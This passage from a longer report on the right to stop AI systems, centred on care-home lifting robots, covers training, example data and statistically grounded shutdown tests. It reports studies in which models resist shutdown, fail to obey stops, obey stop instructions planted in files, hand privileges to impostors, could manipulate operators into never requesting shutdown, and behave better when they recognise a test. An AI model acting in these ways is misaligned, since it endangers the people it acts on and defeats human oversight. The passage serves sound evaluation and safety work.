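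To train a model to accept the stop, a developer might ask it to advise a new care worker whose resident says "stop" halfway through a lift, and to explain why a late breakfast is no reason to continue. The model would practise the reasoning as well as the response. Expecting this training to carry over to physical control is a considerable extrapolation, because a model that gives good advice about a lift may still control one badly.

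Other evidence from Anthropic is less encouraging. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey wrote, in a discussion of the interpretability team's priorities, that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Attempts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results of Kutasov and colleagues, who also found that some training improved little besides the test score.

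Models don't yet follow their developers' rules all the time. In an evaluation by OpenAI, its later GPT-5 models scored in the mid-to-high 80s for compliance with the Model Spec. Newer models have replaced them, and the test measured compliance with the whole document in text conversations, so it can't show how often a robot would obey a stop. But even 87% would be far too low, because if a resident said "stop" once every morning, the robot would carry on about once a week.

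The stop should therefore not depend on training if a switch can carry it out. Nayebi gives another reason by proving that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary hacked agent will ever resist correction, though checking its behaviour over a limited period is feasible. A switch between the software and the motors works regardless of the state of the software. Training is still necessary for what a switch can't do, such as recognising a stiffened arm as an objection or not pressing the resident to change her mind.

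### Whose stops are in the examples

InfoQ (2026) reports that Anthropic uses the constitution to generate synthetic training data, including example interactions and rankings of possible responses. A rule about the people a system acts upon could therefore shape a great many examples. But if a language model invents the residents, they will probably say things like "Please stop, you're hurting my hip," whereas real residents may say "ow", hum, or turn their heads away.

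A useful set of examples would vary the person and the signal separately, so that the system doesn't simply learn to react to a word. For the lifting robot, it might include these:

| Who | Signal | Right response |
|---|---|---|
| Resident in the sling | "No, no" | Halt, ask, and lower her if she doesn't answer |
| Resident in the sling | Stiffens, as she does whenever she is in pain | The same |
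| Resident in the sling | "Stop humming", to her roommate | Pause briefly and ask |
| Roommate | "Stop, the strap's slipping" | Pause, ask the resident and call a care worker to check |
| Visitor | "Stop, and take her to the lounge" | Pause and ask the resident, but don't go to the lounge |
| Manager, by tablet | "Ignore her today, we're late" | Keep obeying her stops |

Care recipients and disabled people should supply many of the signals and help decide which responses are right. They know what an objection looks like when speech is difficult, and which replies feel like pressure. A care worker watching a recording might label a wince as discomfort that will pass, while the woman who winced might say she wanted the robot to stop. If only staff label the recordings, the robot will learn the staff's threshold for stopping.

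Collecting examples in proportion to how common they are would also include too few from the people who most need them. If one resident in 200 objects by humming, a set of 1,000 examples will contain about five examples of humming. The developer would have to seek out more examples of rare signals, pay the people who provide them, and test the robot separately on each kind of signal.

Some residents can't consent to being recorded in distress, and provoking distress in order to record it would be wrong. Families and long-standing carers could instead describe how a resident shows distress, and actors could imitate those signals, though less accurately. A robot can also learn an individual's signals after it arrives in the home. Someone who knows the resident would then need to stand beside her for the first few lifts, when the robot is most likely to miss an objection.

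### Stops from strangers

Training a system to halt for people who aren't its principals could make it too obedient in general. Askell and colleagues warn that narrow training can have broad effects on a model. If Claude learned always to recommend professional help, even when that didn't serve the person, it might generalise this into a belief that it cares more about protecting itself than about meeting people's needs. Similarly, a model that learns to halt whenever anyone says "stop" might start obeying any confident stranger, like the agent that gave its privileges to an impostor.

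The training examples therefore need to include strangers who tell the system to stop, which it should do, and then ask for something it should refuse. For example, a restaurant worker might tell a booking agent to stop calling and then ask for the customer's home address. The agent should stop calling but not give her the address.

Developers have good reason to be wary of outsiders' words. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), since replaced by a newer version, mentions malicious instructions hidden in websites as a way for a third party to mislead a model. Mowshowitz notes that the new version makes manipulation by third parties a separate category of risk. But a genuine "stop" from somebody an agent is harming may reach it the same way an attacker's instruction does, as text on a page or in an email, and a model that learns to ignore all such text will also ignore genuine requests to stop.

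Obeying every instruction to stop would be no better than ignoring them all. Suppose an agent reads 200 web pages for each task, and one page in 500 tells AI agents to stop. If the agent abandoned the task whenever it read such a page, it would fail to finish about a third of its tasks. Anyone who wanted to disrupt it could also post the same instruction.

Limiting what each stop covers solves most of this problem. The owner of a page can reasonably tell an agent to leave that page alone, and the agent can then carry on elsewhere. Many website owners already make this kind of request in a file called robots.txt, which lists the parts of a site that automated visitors should keep out of, although visitors can ignore it. The agent doesn't need to verify who wrote the request, because obeying a false one only means skipping a single page. If it finds an instruction on a page to abandon the whole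 task or to cancel somebody's hospital appointment, it should check with its user first.

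## Testing whether the stop works

A developer that has trained a lifting robot to accept a resident's "stop" still has to test whether the robot obeys. Researchers have run many thousands of shutdown tests on AI systems, mostly software agents, in which the order comes from an operator, a user or an automatic notice. There seems to be no published test in which the order comes from the person the system is acting upon.

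### What shutdown tests measure

The most alarming figures come from a test that deliberately sets a task against a shutdown. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and told them partway through that a shutdown was coming. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. Adding an instruction to comply cut this to 2% or less for OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. The results therefore depend heavily on the model and the wording, and the delay hurt nobody in the scenario.

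Tests in more ordinary scenarios give lower figures, but they measure harmful behavior in general rather than refusal to stop. *The Shadow Self* (Chen, Su and colleagues, 2026) placed 21 models in realistic work scenarios and had another model judge whether they did something harmful, such as deceiving someone or leaking private data. The models did so in 15.8% of the scenarios that involved a threat of shutdown or restriction, compared with 20.9% overall. A model that leaked a file and then shut down when told to would be counted in these figures, while one that ignored a stop but did nothing else wrong might not be.

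The newest results measure obedience more directly. In *ShutdownMod*, Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) inserted shutdown requests into recordings of software agents at work and observed what seven models did next in 63,000 trials. The models could check a signature to confirm that a request came from a trusted operator. The models failed to stop in 0.8% to 3.6% of trials, depending on the set of tasks. GPT-5.6-Sol and Fable 5 did best, failing in at most 0.3% of trials on every set.

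A resident's spoken request to stop has no signature. In a smaller set of runs, Biyani and colleagues removed the signature check, so the request arrived as plain text from an unknown source. They also planted stop requests in files the agents were reading, and the agents were not supposed to obey these. The table gives the results for a set of command-line tasks.

| Model | Failed to obey a verifiable stop | Failed to obey an unverified stop | Obeyed a planted stop |
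|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

A resident calling out from the sling resembles the unverified request more than the verifiable one, and a television character shouting "stop" somewhat resembles the planted one. Fable 5 obeyed nearly all of the operator's verifiable requests but missed nearly a quarter of the unverified ones. Gemini obeyed most requests of every kind, including those it should have ignored. A lifting robot need not face quite the same trade-off, because it can sense who is in the sling, while these models had only text.

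Some tests vary who is speaking. *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark for household robots, tests whether a robot refuses to give a delivery person a tour of the house or information about the residents. This shows whether the robot withholds things from outsiders, not whether it stops for them. *Still Between Us?* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) comes closer, using recordings in which a third party interrupts someone talking to a voice assistant. It suggests a policy of acting on an interruption only if the interruption helps the main user get what they want. An assistant following that policy would probably ignore a third party who said "stop" for her own sake. But developers could adapt the method to test a stop right by substituting another policy.

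### Finishing a task and stopping one

Researchers usually judge a robot by how often it completes its task, but that success rate doesn't measure whether the robot stops when told to. A robot that would ignore the word "stop" loses no points if nobody says it during the test. If somebody does, a robot that obeys leaves the task unfinished and could score worse than one that carries on. *Trust and Task Completion in the World of Consumer AI Agents* (2026) accepts that some pauses by software agents are correct, but its completion score still counts an early stop as a failure.

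A robot that performs its tasks well can still move when nobody has asked it to. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) tested six models that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. In simulation, the models completed 75.5% to 96% of the tasks they were given. When the instruction was blank, all six started moving in every one of 200 episodes, and five of them often completed a task that nobody had requested. Jang and colleagues attribute this to the training data, which has no examples of holding still because every demonstration begins with an instruction and ends with a finished task.

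*DeRail* (2026) tested whether a robot would stop partway through a task. The researchers trained a robot-control model on the instruction "remain still", then switched to that instruction mid-task. The robot often carried on, for example when its gripper was already close to an object. The researchers think such models learn to continue whatever action the scene suggests. That would be dangerous in a robot that lifts people, because when somebody in the sling says "stop", the half-finished lift would suggest continuing.

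*VITA-E* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2025) reports a much better result with a physical humanoid. The system runs two copies of its model, one that works and another that listens and can interrupt it. The robot obeyed all 30 emergency stops. The separate listener may explain why it did better than the model in *DeRail*, which had to interrupt itself. But the user gave the stop commands, and the robot's tasks involved cans and toys, not people.

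### The same lift with four speakers

A test of the stop right could borrow its design from Jang and colleagues, who kept the scene identical and changed only the instruction. Every lift would start from the same position with the same weighted dummy in the sling, and the signal would come at a fixed point. The testers would vary three things:

- **Who gives the stop:** the manager, the care worker, the resident or a visitor.
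- **How they give it:** a clear "stop", "no, no", slurred speech, a squeeze of a bulb or a stiffened arm.
- **What it costs the robot:** 1, 5 or 10 points of task reward.

That makes 60 combinations. Testing each one with 200 three-minute lifts would take 600 hours, so most of the tests would have to run in simulation. The physical robot could then repeat the combinations with the worst results and a random selection of the others.

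Testers have to vary the speaker and the signal separately. If the manager always speaks clearly and the resident always slurs, testers can't tell whether the system responds to them differently because of its speech recognition or because of their rank. One actor could record all the spoken signals, and testers could play each recording from the sling, the doorway and the care worker's usual place. Lee and colleagues do the reverse, keeping the words the same and changing the voice, to test whether an assistant detects that a second person has spoken.

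Varying how many points the robot loses by stopping would show whether it weighs the stop against its task. If it obeys nearly every stop that loses it 1 point but few that lose it 10, it is treating "stop" as one consideration among several. Existing evidence is mixed. In one of Biyani and colleagues' task sets, failures rose from 0.3% near the start of the recording to 1.2% near the end, when an agent presumably had more finished work to lose. In another, they peaked in the middle.

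Each speaker should also give an order that isn't a stop, such as "take her to the lounge". The agents in *Agents of Chaos* did most of what strangers asked, including handing over 124 email records. An agent like that would do well on a test of whether it stops for bystanders, but only because it obeys everyone.

The testers would then record six things:

| Measure | How to record it |
|---|---|
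| Compliance | Whether the robot halts or, for a visitor, pauses and asks the resident |
| Time to halt | From the start of the signal to the end of the movement |
| Harm after the stop | Force on the straps, swinging, and where the dummy comes to rest |
| Attempts to dissuade | Ratings of the robot's replies by people who don't know who gave the stop |
| Later avoidance | How long people who often stop the robot wait for their next lift, compared with people who never do |
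| False stops | Halts during lifts in which nobody gave a stop |

Carey and Everitt point out that defining shutdown by a system's behaviour makes it easier to test, because testers don't have to examine the system's inner workings. All six measures have this advantage, but none is enough by itself. For example, a robot that never moved would score perfectly on compliance.

An average time to halt can be misleading. If a robot halts within half a second in 99% of lifts but takes 20 seconds in the rest, its average is still under 0.7 seconds. The testers should report the slowest halts too.

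Attempts to dissuade are harder to score, but two recent papers on language models offer usable rules. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) has its judge grade replies by what they try to do about a shutdown, not by how polite they are. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) counts practical-sounding objections, such as the risks of a transition, if they serve to avoid shutdown. If a resident has just said "stop", replying "You'll be late for breakfast" would count as dissuasion under these rules, even if it was true and kindly meant, but asking her once whether she wants to go back to bed would not.

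Biyani and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could pass their test by manipulating its operator into never requesting a shutdown. A lifting robot could do the same by leaving the resident's button out of her reach. Testers should give the robot a few minutes with the resident before the signal and record what it does. They should also watch for avoidance in the following weeks.

A system may also behave better when it recognises a test. Biyani and colleagues had two other models estimate how likely each transcript was to come from an evaluation. Their average estimate was about 95% or higher for standard benchmark tasks and 79% for recordings of real developers' work. A dummy in the sling could reveal a test just as clearly, so some test stops should take place during ordinary shifts, with staff who have agreed to be lifted.

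### How many trials are enough

Suppose the robot obeys 196 of 200 stops from the manager (98%) and 160 of 200 from the resident's position (80%). The gap is 18 percentage points. The usual 95% margin of error is:

1.96 × √(0.98 × 0.02/200 + 0.80 × 0.20/200) ≈ 0.059

The true gap is therefore probably between 12 and 24 points, which is clear evidence that the robot treats the two differently. With only 20 trials each, the margin of error would be about 19 points, and the same gap could be due to chance.

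The robot's log should help to explain the gap. The home needs a better microphone or a squeeze bulb if the robot failed to recognise 35 of the 40 stop commands it didn't obey, but a different robot if it recognised 35 of them and carried on.

The calculation also assumes that the trials are independent, which they won't be if a few people supply all the signals. Suppose the resident's 200 trials come from ten people who each say "stop" 20 times. The robot could reach 80% by obeying each person four times in five, or by always obeying eight of them and never the other two. In the second case there are effectively only ten observations, and the margin of error grows from 6 points to about 25. Biyani and colleagues allow for a similar problem by treating all the trials on one task as a group. For a care home, the result for the worst-served person matters more than the average, because that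 person may be unable to stop the robot at all.

Even a perfect score leaves some doubt about the robot's true failure rate. If the robot missed 1% of stops, it would have about a 5% chance of getting through 300 trials without a miss, since 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05. As a rule of thumb, when no trial fails, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is 3 divided by the number of trials. That is 1% for 300 trials and about 10% for the 30 emergency stops that Liu and colleagues tested.

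Whether a 1% miss rate is acceptable depends on how often people say "stop". In a home where residents stop six lifts every morning, the robot would miss a stop about once every 17 days. Showing that it misses no more than one stop in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. Running that many trials is feasible for a button but very laborious for a stiffened arm, which is another reason to give a button to residents who can use one.

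### Trials with disabled and older people

Disabled and older people have to take part in the tests, including people with impaired speech and people with dementia. A dummy can't slur a word, flinch or change its mind, and an actor can only imitate someone who does. But repeated lifts are tiring and can damage fragile skin. For most trials, the participant could lie on a bed beside the robot and signal it to stop while the sling holds a weighted dummy. This tests whether the robot recognises her signal without lifting her.

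It doesn't test how she sounds when frightened or when the sling is pressing on her chest. A smaller group would need to be in the sling themselves, at first only a few centimetres above a mattress. They should start only after the robot has halted safely with dummies covering the full range of body weights.

In some lifts, a light or a tap on the hand should tell participants when to stop the robot, which gives an exact starting point for timing the halt. In others, participants should stop it only if they want to. The cued stops test the machine, while the free ones help to show whether people feel able to use the control. If someone stops the robot promptly on cue but puts up with a painful strap in a free lift, the control works but isn't protecting her.

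Participants have to be able to withdraw consent to the trial as easily as consent to being lifted. The researchers should treat every "stop" as real, even if they cued it, and pay participants the same amount if they leave early. If a participant can't consent for herself, any sign of resistance should end the session. English law already requires something close to this in research.

An experimenter also needs a stop that doesn't depend on the software under test. It should act directly on the motors and brake and keep supporting the participant's weight. Because the button holder in *Somatic Safety* took about nine seconds to press, the experimenter needs a written rule, such as pressing if the robot hasn't begun to slow within one second. Each press under this rule counts as a missed stop, since the safeguard would otherwise make the robot look better than it is. If the experimenter presses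 sooner because the participant looks distressed, the result of that trial is unknown, and the researchers should report how often this happened.

The number of participants limits what such a trial can prove. If 24 people take part and the robot recognises "stop" from all of them, the same reasoning as before shows that it could still fail to recognise it from about 12% of similar people, however many times each participant said it. A manufacturer would need to recruit separately for each kind of signal and keep checking after the robot arrives in a home.

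### What developers publish

Few care homes could run these tests themselves, so they would depend on what developers disclose. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) searched 63 public documents about AI agents for what an agent can do and how people can check, interrupt, repair or challenge its actions. Of these documents, 46 were research papers and the rest were mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks.

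Of the 63 documents, 40 clearly described the tools an agent could use, and 37 clearly described a record of its actions. Only 6 clearly described a check before a consequential action, and 2 a way to undo or repair the effects. Just one clearly described a way for someone to contest an action and get it reviewed, and that was a general paper on designing AI that people can challenge, not a description of a working agent. Another 28 partly described a way to do this. Yet 30 documents clearly discussed effects on people other than the user, often without describing anything those people could do.

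The count covers only public documents. A developer may have a complaints procedure or a stop control that it hasn't described, and a research paper about an agent's abilities may have no reason to mention either. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents for their detail rather than to form a representative sample, and one person did the main coding. The audit is therefore evidence of how little an outsider can find out, but not of how many agents lack these controls. Contesting an action is also different from stopping it, and a description of either wouldn't prove that it works. A care home choosing a lifting robot should ask the manufacturer how many times it tested the stop control, how many stops were missed and how long the slowest stop took, with separate figures for staff, residents and visitors.
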